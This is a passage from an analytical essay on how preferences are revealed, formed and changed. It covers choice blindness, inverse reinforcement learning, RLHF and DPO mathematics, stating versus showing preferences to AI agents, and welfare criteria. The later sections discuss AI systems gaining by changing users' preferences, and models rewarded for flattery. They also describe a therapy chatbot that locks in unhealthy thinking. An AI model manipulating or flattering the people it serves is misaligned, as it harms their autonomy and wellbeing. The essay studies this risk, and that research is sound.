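People may change their minds while they compare the options, rather than after they have chosen. Someone choosing between two beach holidays may notice for the first time that one involves a long flight, and her later rating will reflect it. *Choice-induced preference change under a sequential sampling model framework* reports that spread is especially large for difficult choices, and that it goes with faster and more confident decisions. The link with speed and confidence fits a person whose view of the options becomes clear as she compares them. The link with difficulty doesn't decide between this explanation and dissonance reduction, which Lee and Holyoak (2024) describe as the common explanation of spread, because difficult choices should also produce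 more dissonance.

The control group in Chen and Risen's experiments can't show whether choosing or comparing changed the rankings, because before the second ranking its members had neither chosen between the two prints nor had any reason to compare them closely. The blind choice separates the two, but the ambiguity about belief remains. The average of 0.40 may therefore combine the effects of several processes.

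The difference matters for the circle. If comparing the holidays changes how the woman ranks them, she ranks one higher before she chooses it, and that ranking can explain her choice. This is close to Dewey's account, in which a unified preference emerges from deliberation. If choosing changes her ranking, the new ranking can explain only her later choices, as in self-herding.

### Reasons for a choice nobody made

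In experiments on *choice blindness*, people choose one of two options and the experimenter secretly swaps it for the other. *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time* describes a version in which shoppers tasted two flavours of jam, picked their favourite, and then explained their choice while tasting the flavour they had rejected. Many people in these experiments don't notice the swap and give reasons for choosing the option they had rejected. Those reasons can't have caused their original choice.

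This weakens one kind of evidence for mentalism, the polite guest's honest account of why he took the smaller apple, because a person can be honest about his reasons and still get them wrong. Choice blindness shows that the shoppers' later explanations are poor evidence of what their preference was or what produced it. It doesn't show that they had no preference when they chose.

Johansson et al. (2013) tested whether misleading people about which option they chose affects their later choices. Participants chose the more attractive of two faces, and on some trials the experimenters led them to believe they had chosen the other one. Participants later chose from the same pairs again and rated each face individually. When they had been misled about a pair, they more often chose the face they had originally rejected, and they also rated it as more attractive.

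Chen and Risen's objection is much weaker against this result. If the first choice reveals a stable preference, people should continue to favour the face they actually chose. Instead, participants shifted towards the face they had rejected, because they thought they had chosen it. As with blind choice, they may have drawn a false conclusion about their own tastes, but here that conclusion also affected what they chose next. If preferences are dispositions to choose, then their preferences changed, whatever they believed about them.

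It is less clear how long such changes last. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* reproduced the blindness in Singapore but found no effect on how people rated the faces two weeks later. PsyPost's *Our preferences change to reflect the choices we make* describes a study in which people chose between similar holiday destinations and still rated their choices more highly three years later. As in the blind-choice experiment, this happened only when they had chosen for themselves, not when a computer had told them what to choose. The results may differ because holidays give people more to think about afterwards than a stranger's face does.

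So if Sartre's student stays with his mother, he may sincerely report three years later that he always cared more about her than about the war. Part of that attachment may have developed because he stayed, and he could not easily tell which part by asking himself.

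## Can a machine recover a person's ranking from that person's choices?

A machine that had watched everything Sartre's student ever did might seem better placed than he is to work out how he ranks his options, and engineers have a practical reason to build one. In *reinforcement learning*, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Its designers specify the reward with a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. If they want the system to serve a particular person, the function should assign higher numbers to whatever that person ranks higher, but designers rarely know how to write such a function. *Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from the person's behaviour and looks for a reward function that the behaviour would maximise.

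Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that repeating an expert driver's exact movements would not work on a highway, because the traffic is different each time. They instead try to recover what the driver cares about, which a car could use to choose its actions in new traffic. Their method assumes that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of features the designers already know, such as speed or distance from other cars. Even with this assumption, they don't guarantee that the method will find the expert's true reward function.

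### Many rewards for one behaviour

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, found that many reward functions fit the behaviour of any person who always acts optimally. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the simplest example, a reward of zero everywhere. Every action then gets the same reward, so every policy is optimal. For the same reason, Afriat had to assume that a shopper always prefers more to less. Ng and Russell suggest choosing a reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by as much as possible. That rules out the zero reward, but it may attribute stronger preferences to a person than she has.

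Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless, because adding a constant to all the rewards, or doubling them, usually doesn't change which option ranks higher. Other changes matter more. Suppose a woman walks to work and can go past a café, and we have a reward function that fits her route. If we add 5 for arriving at the café and subtract 5 for leaving it, every walk that ends at work has the same total as before. So if she doesn't discount later rewards, we can't tell from her route which of the two functions is hers. They would rank her options differently only if she could end her walk in the café.

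Economists who estimate preferences from a series of decisions have the same difficulty. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), different combinations of rewards, beliefs about what will happen, and patience can produce the same policy. As with Ann and her umbrella, economists can find some of these only by fixing others. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that they can find rewards by assuming a value for one reference action in each situation. The other rewards then follow from these values, which nobody observed.

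### A woman who always turns left

So far we have assumed that the woman chooses what is best for her. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function and a *planner*, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner includes all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes.

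Suppose the woman comes to a fork every morning and turns left. Here are three accounts of her.

| Account | Planner | Reward for left | Reward for right | What a taxi should do for her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | Take the higher reward | 1 | 0 | Turn left |
| Contrary | Take the lower reward | −1 | 0 | Turn right |
| Habitual | Turn left whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | Either |

All three accounts predict a left turn every morning. Rubinstein and Salant's man, who always chose what would make him least happy, fits the contrary account. If we allow any planner, we can also give the woman any reward function, because a planner that ignores rewards can still produce her policy.

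Watching her at more forks doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the machine already knows what she would do in every situation. An observer could solve the café problem, by contrast, by seeing her act optimally in enough different surroundings. Asking her doesn't help by itself either, because her answer is more behaviour. A machine that takes "I like going left" as evidence has to assume that people usually tell the truth about what they like.

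*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares such accounts to two physical theories that make exactly the same predictions, so that a physicist can use either. A machine that only had to predict the woman's turns could likewise use any row of the table, but a taxi that chooses for her can't. Suppose it knows only that one direction is worth 1 to her and the other −1. If it picks a direction, she may get 2 less than she would from the better one. If it tosses a coin, she gets 1 less on average, whichever direction she likes. In general, a machine that knows nothing about the reward function can't guarantee a shortfall smaller than half the worst possible one.

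### Why simplicity does not help

When several theories fit the evidence, scientists usually favour the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward function. Any such pair determines the woman's policy, so the program can't be much shorter than one that produces the policy alone. But a program that contains the policy needs only a short addition to produce any account in the table. The addition can make the policy a habit, give a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does, or reverse both the reward and the planner. The programs for all three accounts are therefore close to the minimum length.

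Reversing the signs also works on much more realistic accounts. Whatever the right planner and reward function are, reversing both leaves the behaviour unchanged and makes the program barely longer. So a machine can't use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from the exact opposite.

The right account of a person's choices is probably longer than the simple ones, though Armstrong and Mindermann offer this as a conjecture. In the experiment by Ariely and colleagues, students offered more for a keyboard when their social security numbers ended in high digits. On a sensible account, they didn't care about the digits, and we have to specify how much the digits distorted each offer. On a shorter account, they wanted to pay more when their digits were high, and did so perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann's evidence includes findings that people in different cultures explain the same behaviour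 differently, which suggests that behaviour alone doesn't determine the explanation. The result about reversed signs doesn't depend on the conjecture, though it assumes a programming language in which reversing signs is easy.

They regard their result as an instance of David Hume's claim that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. The comparison fits if the reward function represents what the woman *ought* to get. If it represents what she wants, it describes her mind, and a mentalist can look for evidence there. Brain recordings might show, for example, whether she compares the two directions or turns left without considering either. It would be harder to use recordings to tell the rational account from the contrary one, because taking the higher of two numbers is the same process as taking the lower after changing their signs. Researchers would first have to know which signals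 go with wanting something.

### Assumptions about how people err

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the machine needs *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They argue that people must share some of these assumptions, because people constantly judge what others want and where others have gone wrong, and their judgments often agree.

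The most common assumption is that people are *noisily rational*. They sometimes make mistakes, but the more an option is worth to them, the more likely they are to choose it. This rules out the contrary account, because a contrary person is more likely to choose what is worth less. It also rules out the habitual account, because a noisily rational person who got no reward either way would turn left only half the time.

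The assumption of noisy rationality fails when people repeatedly make the same mistake. Suppose a man means to go to bed at eleven but stays up with his phone every night. A machine that treats mistakes as random will infer that he prefers the phone, with more confidence each night. In 2015, Owain Evans and his colleagues tried to infer people's preferences together with particular biases, such as giving too much weight to the near future. This would help to infer the man's preference if his bias were one of those included in the model. But the machine would also need some reason to attribute his late nights to a bias rather than a preference.

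In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider a person who is still learning to act well, such as a newcomer to a city. They study two kinds of learner. The first kind's average shortfall from the best fixed course of action shrinks towards zero, and the second gradually becomes noisily rational. They prove guarantees for a method of inferring the learner's reward function in some versions of the problem, and prove that no such guarantee is possible in others.

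These approaches all exclude some accounts before looking at the choices. That is reasonable, since hardly anyone would believe the contrary account of the woman. But we reject that account because of what we know about people in general, which we didn't learn from her left turns.

For a behaviourist, the rational account of the woman is correct by definition. The problem with this answer is clearest in the case of the man with the phone. If his choices define his ranking, then he ranks staying up highest, and a machine that helps him get to bed is working against his preferences.

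### Training assistants on comparisons

Developers of AI assistants use a version of noisy rationality when they train language models on human judgements, a method called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure.

1. Developers train a language model on examples of good replies.
2. The model writes two replies to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. From many such comparisons, developers train a *reward model* that gives each reply a score.
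3. They train the assistant to write replies with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the model they had after the first step.

To turn comparisons into scores, developers usually rely on the *Bradley–Terry model*. If *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the scores of two replies, it gives the probability that a person picks A:

P(A over B) = e^*r*(A) / (e^*r*(A) + e^*r*(B))

The odds of picking A are then e^(*r*(A) − *r*(B)) to 1, so the difference between the scores is the natural logarithm of the odds. If people pick A 75 percent of the time, the odds are 3 to 1 and the difference is ln 3, about 1.10. For 90 percent it is ln 9, about 2.20, and for 99 percent it is about 4.60, but no finite difference gives 100 percent.

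The difference therefore measures how reliably people pick one reply over another, which may not match how much they care. One person may think spelling hardly matters but always pick the reply without a spelling mistake. Another may care a great deal about medical accuracy but recognise the more accurate reply only three times out of four. The first person's choices will produce the larger difference.

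The model also predicts the results of comparisons missing from its data. If people pick A over B 75 percent of the time and B over C 75 percent of the time, the score differences add up to 2 ln 3, so they should pick A over C 90 percent of the time. If they instead pick C over A 75 percent of the time, their choices form a cycle that no scores can produce. With equal numbers of each comparison, the best-fitting scores are then all the same, as they would be if people had picked at random.

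### What a figure of 75 percent can mean

Suppose two people compare the same replies many times. The developers ask for each judgement in one of four wordings, using each wording equally often, but record only which reply won.

| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady, mild preference for A | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Answer depends on the wording | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 75% |

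The reward model gives A an advantage of 1.10 in both cases. This is a fair summary of the person with a steady preference. The other person never wavers once she has read the question, and the developers could learn more about her from what the fourth wording made her notice. If they had used only that wording, they would have concluded that she prefers B. A group in which three-quarters always pick A and the rest always pick B would also produce 1.10, although nobody in it has a mild preference.

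*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that comparisons identify only differences between rewards, and only for the kinds of replies that people compared. It also concludes that the result depends on how developers combine different people's judgements, and that it measures welfare only if there is a further reason to interpret it that way.

### Reading a reward off a trained assistant

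Rafailov and colleagues found a way to train an assistant on comparisons without a separate reward model. They began with the policy that best solves the third step of the usual procedure. Let π₀(*y*|*x*) be the probability that the starting model gives reply *y* to prompt *x*, and π(*y*|*x*) the probability after ideal training. Then

π(*y*|*x*) = π₀(*y*|*x*) × e^(*r*(*x*,*y*)/β) / *Z*(*x*)

Here β sets the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and *Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

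*r*(*x*,*y*) = β ln(π(*y*|*x*) / π₀(*y*|*x*)) + β ln *Z*(*x*)

A reply's reward depends on how much more likely training made it, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two replies to the same prompt, so the prompt term cancels. *Direct preference optimization* uses this to adjust the assistant's own probabilities until they fit the human comparisons.

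For example, suppose the starting model is equally likely to give A or B, and people pick A 75 percent of the time. If β is 1, the ideal assistant also gives A 75 percent of the time. If β is 1/2, the odds are squared, and it gives A 90 percent of the time. If β is 1/10, it gives B less than once in 50,000 replies. How consistently the assistant gives the answer that people mildly prefer therefore depends on β, which the developers choose.

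One can also infer the rewards from the assistant's behaviour, but the behaviour alone isn't enough. If the assistant gives A 75 percent of the time and β is 1, A's reward advantage is ln 3 if the starting model gave A half the time, but zero if the starting model already gave A 75 percent of the time. Without β, one can't determine the scale of the rewards. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people travel, describes the same problem in human data. Researchers can rescale the rewards, adjust the assumed randomness to match, and predict exactly the same journeys.

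The part of the reward that depends only on the prompt can take any value. Adding 100 to the reward for every reply to one prompt changes neither the comparisons the model predicts nor the best policy. So the trained assistant may show which of two answers to the same medical question people favoured, or which of two poems written for the same prompt, but not whether a good medical answer is worth more than a good poem.

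As with Arrow's theorem, the mathematics doesn't show that the assistant consults a score before it replies, or that the people who made the comparisons had a ranking in mind.

### People who contradict their own ratings

Experiments on preference reversal give reason to doubt that people's choices always reflect their preferences. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should check whether they do before deciding how to combine people's answers. They accept that someone who picks A in 75 percent of contexts may have a real but weak preference, and that training on it can be defensible. They object to treating answers the same way when the person has no view, or when the answer depends on something the assistant shouldn't learn from, such as the order of the replies.

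They examined two existing datasets in which people gave ratings from 0 to 100. In PRISM, they found 683 pairs of very similar items rated by the same person, and the two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 136 of those pairs (20 percent). They also report that the typical person's ratings differed by that much in 56 percent of that person's pairs. Both figures can be right only if the more consistent half of the people supplied at least about 64 percent of the pairs, so neither figure alone describes the dataset well.

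Ghafouri and colleagues then looked at 44 of the inconsistent cases in which the prompt and reply were identical. One person had rated the reply "Hi there!" to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers classified 25 cases as *non-attitudes*, where the person had no real preference, and 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. Another four seemed to be misread tasks, and one seemed to be a genuine but unsettled view. They report that all the inconsistencies on generic content were non-attitudes. But they define a non-attitude partly by whether the content gives anyone a basis for a preference, so this pattern follows largely from their definition.

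The other dataset, PluriHarms, contains people's ratings of how harmful prompts are. The researchers picked three pairs of prompts that they judged to mean the same thing in different words. In 16.7 percent of 281 observations, a person's ratings of the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

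These inconsistencies do not cancel out. The more consistent half of the people rated prompts as more harmful than the other half did, by 13.2 points on average, and excluding the most inconsistent people changed the majority's verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues describe the 13.2 points as the effect of this exclusion, but removing half the people would move the average only about half that far. The consistent people are also not clearly better judges. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to contradict herself, so she may look consistent without having thought harder about any prompt.

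Consistency tests also miss differences in how people interpret what they are asked to rate. If one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both can rate replies with perfect consistency while measuring different things. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether excluding inconsistent people, or giving their ratings less weight, would produce better assistants.

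### Telling an assistant or showing it

A person could avoid some of these difficulties by telling an assistant what she wants. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) tested whether people communicate their preferences better by describing them or by making choices. Online participants in the United States first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. Then, with those choices still available to them, they spent at least a minute writing instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. Finally, they made their own choices from 13 new but similar pairs.

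Ellis and Huang gave one agent the person's first 13 choices and another the person's written instructions. Both agents used the language model Claude Opus 4.5 to predict the person's later choices. Participants had reason to take each task seriously, because a lottery chosen by them or by one of the agents could determine their bonus. Ellis and Huang analyzed data from 267 people, after excluding those who wrote nothing useful or pasted text into their instructions.

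| What the agent received | Later choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| The person's 13 choices | 74% |
| Instructions that an AI wrote from those choices | 73% |

Choices did better than instructions by a statistically clear but small margin, less than half a question out of 13. Two choices were enough to match the instructions if they came from the harder pairs or from pairs designed to test for common departures from expected utility. Two choices from easy pairs weren't enough, presumably because most people answer those alike.

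The agent that received the AI's instructions did about as well as the one that received the choices, so a written description can convey the information. People's own instructions were less informative, averaging 239 characters against 1,546 for the AI's. When Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with GPT-5.4, the main results were similar, though that model's instructions did no better than people's own.

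An agent that knew nothing about the person did 15 points better than a coin toss. Seeing 13 choices added only 9 more points. Most of the agent's advantage over chance therefore came from general expectations about how people choose between lotteries, which is the kind of knowledge that Armstrong and Mindermann say a machine must bring to the task.

The agents had more trouble predicting people whose choices departed from expected utility theory. One test offered a choice between a prize for certain and an 80 percent chance of a larger prize, then divided both chances by four, to 25 and 20 percent. The theory implies that a person should pick the same prize both times, but many people switch from the smaller to the larger. Each departure of this kind lowered the success of the agent given written instructions by 4.1 points and that of the agent given the person's choices by 2.6. The two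 agents did about equally well for people who showed no departures. People whose preferences don't fit the theory may also find them harder to describe.

Participants didn't know which method suited them. When they had to let one of the two agents decide for them, and the agents differed in accuracy, 56 percent picked the more accurate one, which is not significantly better than guessing.

Ellis and Huang count a prediction as correct if it matches what the person later chose. That standard favours choices over instructions whenever people fail to choose as they mean to. If a participant writes that she wants the highest average payment but keeps misjudging which lottery has it, an agent that repeats her mistakes will look more accurate than one that follows her instructions. Ellis and Huang recognise that a person's true preferences may be unclear when her words and actions differ.

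Developers still have to decide what an assistant should do in such cases. When the two agents disagreed, Ellis and Huang gave both kinds of information to a single agent. Claude followed the written instructions 67 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4 followed them 49 percent.

### When an assistant misreads the menu

A person who lets an assistant choose for her may want to do the reverse and recover the ranking behind its recommendations. In *Choice via AI* (2026), Kops and Tsakas model an assistant that may misidentify which options are on the menu, but always recommends the highest of those it identifies by a fixed ranking. They assume only that adding options to a menu never removes any from the set the assistant identifies.

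Suppose a traveller can take a direct flight, a connecting flight or a night train, and her assistant confuses the train with the connecting flight.

| Menu | How the assistant reads it | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Direct | Direct |
| Connecting | Connecting | Connecting |
| Train | Connecting | Connecting |
| Direct, connecting | Direct, connecting | Direct |
| Direct, train | Direct, connecting | Direct |
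| Connecting, train | Connecting | Connecting |
| All three | Direct, connecting | Direct |

The traveller can't see the middle column. By the usual rule of revealed preference, the assistant ranks the direct flight above the train, because it recommended the flight when the train was available. But it may never have considered the train. Kops and Tsakas propose a more cautious rule. If the assistant recommends the connecting flight from a small menu and the direct flight from a larger menu that includes the small one, it ranks the direct flight higher. The assistant must have considered the connecting flight to recommend it from the small menu, and they assume it therefore also considered that flight in the larger one.

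Under this rule, the direct flight ranks above the connecting flight, but the train could be anywhere in the assistant's ranking. If the traveller ranks the train last, the assistant's recommendation from the full menu suits her perfectly. But the assistant might rank the train first, and it would then recommend the train once someone corrected its reading of the menu.

Kops and Tsakas prove that the traveller can recover the whole ranking if the assistant also reads one menu as part of another only when the first is part of the second. The assistant in the table breaks this condition because it reads "train" and "connecting" as the same menu. An assistant that meets the condition can still swap the names of options, but it has to swap them the same way in every menu. The traveller can learn the swaps by asking about each option alone, and then learn the ranking by asking about pairs.

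An assistant that reads every menu correctly satisfies the weak axiom. Kops and Tsakas also state the converse, that an assistant satisfying the axiom can be treated as reading every menu correctly, but this holds only if the assistant always recommends something on the menu. An assistant that answered "direct flight" to every request would never violate the axiom as they write it, even when the traveller had asked it to choose between two other options.

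## How should one act for someone whose ranking is unsettled or can be changed?

If the traveller has a ranking of her own, her assistant's advice either suits it or doesn't. Many people who need help have less settled rankings. Ariely and colleagues found that students' social security numbers could influence what they would pay for a keyboard. Suppose one student would offer $56 after thinking about a high number and $16 after thinking about a low one. A friend shopping for her finds the keyboard at $30 and must decide whether to buy it. Governments, doctors and AI assistants also decide for people whose wishes vary like this, and some can change what those people want.

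### Following the choices that agree

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose that a helper should follow a person's choices where they agree and accept that there is no answer where they conflict. On their criterion, x is better for someone than y if that person never chooses y when x is available. The keyboard is better for the student than $10, because she would pay that much whatever number she had thought about. $60 is better for her than the keyboard, because she would never pay that much. But neither the keyboard nor $30 is better than the other, because she would buy at $30 after thinking about some numbers and refuse after thinking about others.

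Bernheim and Rangel call the number an *ancillary condition*, a feature of the situation that may affect her choice but doesn't matter to someone judging which outcome is better for her. The time of day can be another. They suggest separating such conditions from features of the options by asking what would change if somebody else chose for her. If a planner picks a red car for her, the car is still red but is no longer one she picked at noon, so the time is an ancillary condition rather than a feature of the car.

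This test helps with the case of Sen's polite guest, who likes big apples but doesn't want to seem greedy. He wouldn't seem greedy if his host put the largest apple on his plate, so the greed lies in choosing it. His choices at the table therefore conflict with his choices at home, and the criterion doesn't rank the large apple against the medium one. A host who knows why the guest holds back can still give him the large one, but must rely on more than the guest's choices to do so.

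The criterion never produces a cycle. Suppose that, for Sartre's student, it ranked staying above the resistance group, the group above England, and England above staying. If he faced all three, he would have to choose one when a better one was available, which by definition he never does. The proof assumes he would choose something from every finite menu, so like Arrow's theorem it relies on many choices he will never make.

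For example, suppose he would choose staying over joining the group, joining the group over going to England, and going to England over staying, but would stay if he had all three options. Staying is then better than joining the group, which is better than going to England. Staying and going to England remain unranked, because he would choose England if those were his only two options but would stay if he could also join the group. An adviser should therefore recommend staying if the group would accept him, but has nothing to recommend if it turns him away.

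Bernheim and Rangel prove that no other criterion ranks more pairs without sometimes ranking against what the person would choose from the same menu. The criterion can still leave many pairs unranked, because a single contrary choice in one circumstance removes a verdict. Counting more circumstances can therefore only reduce the number of verdicts. They concede that if we counted every conceivable circumstance, people's choices might conflict too often to be a useful guide. They therefore allow a helper to discard some choices if there is a good reason, such as the person being confused when making them.

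Some of the gaps are reasonable. In one of their examples, a shopper takes strawberry jam whenever there is only one other flavour, but takes nothing when there are thirty, so strawberry jam and nothing are both acceptable outcomes for him when he faces all thirty. We can't tell from his choices whether he was overwhelmed and would have been glad of the jam, or was right to walk away.

When a person has a consistent ranking in each circumstance, and could face any menu in any of them, the criterion counts one option as better than another only if it ranks higher in every circumstance. In the keyboard example, the option must rank higher whichever number the student thinks about.

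### Correcting choices for error

Many behavioural economists want to reach more verdicts than this allows. They distinguish the utility function that fits a person's choices from the one that measures how well the person's life goes, and attribute the difference to mistakes.

Suppose a man means to go to bed at eleven but stays up with his phone. The extra time on his phone is worth 6 to him, and the tiredness it causes tomorrow is worth −10. He gives anything in the future half the weight he gives the present.

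| When he considers it | Value of the phone | Cost of tiredness | Total for staying up |
|---|---|---|---|
| At noon, with both in the future | 3 | 5 | −2 |
| At eleven at night | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| With equal weight on present and future | 6 | 10 | −4 |

At noon he plans to go to bed, and at eleven he changes his mind. Economists who treat the extra weight on the present as an error use the last row and conclude that he should go to bed. But his choices alone can't settle which one to trust, and Bernheim and Rangel point out that one could argue for either. At noon he is far enough from the temptation to think clearly, but he may properly appreciate the pleasure only when it is at hand.

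The economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden object that such corrections assume a consistent ranking inside the person, which may not exist. The assumption seems harmless in the phone example because we stipulated that the phone was worth 6 and the tiredness 10. The objection is much stronger against correcting the student's offer for the keyboard. We could stop her from thinking about her social security number, but she might then start from the last price she saw in a shop. There may be no price that she would offer if nothing influenced her. Averaging her two offers gives $36, but we have no reason to think she ever valued the keyboard at that. Bernheim also sees serious conceptual difficulties in inferring people's well-being from their choices.

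The objection doesn't rule out every correction. If the student orders the keyboard because she thinks it will work with her computer, and it won't, her friend can safely cancel the order. The friend needs to know only what she wanted it for, not how she ranks keyboards against money in general.

### What a person would want after reflection

A more ambitious proposal is to act on *idealized preferences*, the ones a person would have after learning the relevant facts and thinking them through. This seems sensible if the student plans to leave for England because he believes his aunt will look after his mother, but the aunt has died. He would want to know, and a friend can guess how the news would affect his plans. It is less clear what to do if he knows all the facts and still can't decide.

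The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises a difficulty for people who think there is no independent truth about what is valuable. If they say that what is valuable for someone is whatever that person would conclude at the end of reflection, then there is no outside standard for the reflection to meet. Carlsmith compares this to drawing a map without a territory. If the reflection ended in a wish to maximize the number of bricks, bricks would be what mattered for that person.

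Different ways of reflecting may also lead to different conclusions. Suppose the student could spend a month with his mother and then a month with soldiers of the Free French, or the reverse. He would hear the same stories and facts either way. But the first month might shape how he understood the second, so that he would decide to stay if he began with his mother and to leave if he began with the soldiers. We have to choose one of these ways of reflecting before we can say what he would want after reflection.

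We could use whichever method of reflection he now favours. But he may be as torn about how to reflect as about where to go. He may also favour a poor method, such as consulting only the priest who will tell him what he wants to hear, and reflection was supposed to correct that kind of mistake. We could instead use the method he would favour after reflecting, but then we first have to choose how he should reflect. Each month of reflection may leave him convinced that he began in the right place, much as each of Nozick's self-subsuming principles supports its own adoption.

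If every sensible way of reflecting led the student to stay, an adviser would have good reason to recommend staying without choosing among them. This again relies on unanimity, but among ways of reflecting rather than circumstances of choice. The student can't go through every way of reflecting, however, so the adviser would have to guess the results.

### When helping changes the ranking

A helper who deals with a person every day may also change what that person wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the usual model of reinforcement learning to cover this possibility.

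In the usual model, the reward function is fixed. Carroll and colleagues instead allow an action to change the person's "cognitive state", which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, so the value of an event can depend on which state we use to evaluate it. They call a case *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best by all the reward functions the person could come to have.

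Suppose an app shows a woman either news or gossip in each of two periods. At first, news is worth 2 to her and gossip 1. After one period of gossip, news is worth 0 to her and gossip 5, and this change lasts. News doesn't change her ranking.

| How we evaluate both periods | All news | All gossip |
|---|---|---|
| By her first ranking | 2 + 2 = 4 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| By the ranking that gossip gives her | 0 + 0 = 0 | 5 + 5 = 10 |
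| By the ranking she holds at each moment | 2 + 2 = 4 | 1 + 5 = 6 |
| By the ranking each plan leaves her with | 2 + 2 = 4 | 5 + 5 = 10 |

News wins by her first ranking, and gossip wins in the other three rows. One period of each never comes first.

Carroll and colleagues argue that developers already use some of these standards without having chosen them. A recommender system that learns from clicks comes closest to the third row, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Training a language model on human judgements can resemble the last row, because people judge a reply after reading it. If flattery in the reply has won them over, the model is rewarded for it.

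The third row adds a number from one ranking to a number from another, and it is unclear what justifies this. Suppose we divide all the numbers in her later ranking by ten, so that news is still worth 0 and gossip is worth 0.5. She still ranks the options in the same order, but gossip now scores 1.5 in the third row and 1 in the fourth, so news wins both. The first two rows are safer because each uses a single ranking, and dividing its numbers by ten doesn't change which plan wins.

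The numbers don't show that gossip is bad for her, either. If they described a shift from pop songs to opera instead of from news to gossip, many people would call it an education. Carroll and colleagues likewise find that influences with the same mathematics can seem objectionable or desirable, depending on the story behind them.

### How far ahead the system plans

A system that planned only one period at a time would show her news, worth 2, rather than gossip, worth 1. It would have no incentive to change her ranking, because it would ignore the benefit in the next period. Some researchers therefore recommend short planning horizons as a safeguard.

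Over a long horizon, changing someone's ranking can raise her total reward even if the change is very unpleasant at first. Say the first period of gossip were worth −100. Judged by the ranking she holds at each moment, all news and all gossip would tie over 35 periods, and gossip would score higher over 36 or more. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for cases with two rankings and a permanent change from one to the other. If the person's average reward after the change can exceed the best average without it, a system that plans far enough ahead does best by causing the change.

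Short horizons are risky too. If gossip were worth 3 to the woman at first, a system that planned only one period ahead would show it to her immediately and change her ranking as a side effect. Planning further ahead should help with clickbait, which attracts people now and disappoints them later. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

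### Evidence from existing systems

The model shows what a system could gain by changing someone's preferences, but not whether existing systems do so. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites several field studies. An experiment with 689,003 Facebook users found that changing what appeared in their feeds shifted the emotions they expressed. In another experiment, before the 2018 US elections, people who lost access to Facebook consumed less news, became less politically polarized and reported greater well-being. Other research suggests that recommender systems make people's consumption more alike without making them more satisfied.

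It is hard to tell from these effects on feelings, opinions and habits whether anyone's ranking changed, because a platform can change someone's choices by changing the menu. People without Facebook may have read less news because less of it reached them, and people who see similar recommendations may pick similar things without their tastes becoming more alike.

For conversational AI, Kanwal and Tran cite a 2025 *Guardian* article about people who marry their chatbots and a 2025 review of ethical problems with such systems in mental health care. The article shows that some users become deeply attached, but not how many do, or what they would have wanted without the chatbots. A better test would randomly assign people to a system trained on their reactions or to one that wasn't, and later offer both groups the same options. Experiments on people's own choices found a modest effect on how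 they later rated the options. Multiplying that effect by the thousands of small choices an app can influence would be a guess.

### Keeping to the first ranking

A designer could record the woman's ranking before she uses the app and serve that ranking from then on. This works in the example, because she gets news, but it works less well if she starts using the app after a month of reading gossip elsewhere. The app would then serve a taste she had just acquired, and if she began to tire of gossip, it would try to revive her interest. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". They imagine a therapy chatbot that learns a man's preferences while he approves of his own unhealthy patterns of thought. It encourages those patterns, although he would have come to question them without the chatbot.

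Serving a person's initial ranking can also change that ranking. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy, but he won't pursue this ambition unless his AI assistant motivates him. Once he becomes a poet, he hates the life. An assistant that serves his initial ranking will encourage him to start and then to continue, however miserable he becomes.

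It is also hard to say why the first ranking should have authority over later ones, since it is often first only because the designer happened to ask at that point.

### Leaving the ranking alone

Another remedy is to forbid the system to influence the person's ranking. Carroll and colleagues count a system as influencing someone if that person's rankings develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing. They consider a rule that excludes every policy with such an influence, then picks the best of the rest by the ranking the person holds at each moment.

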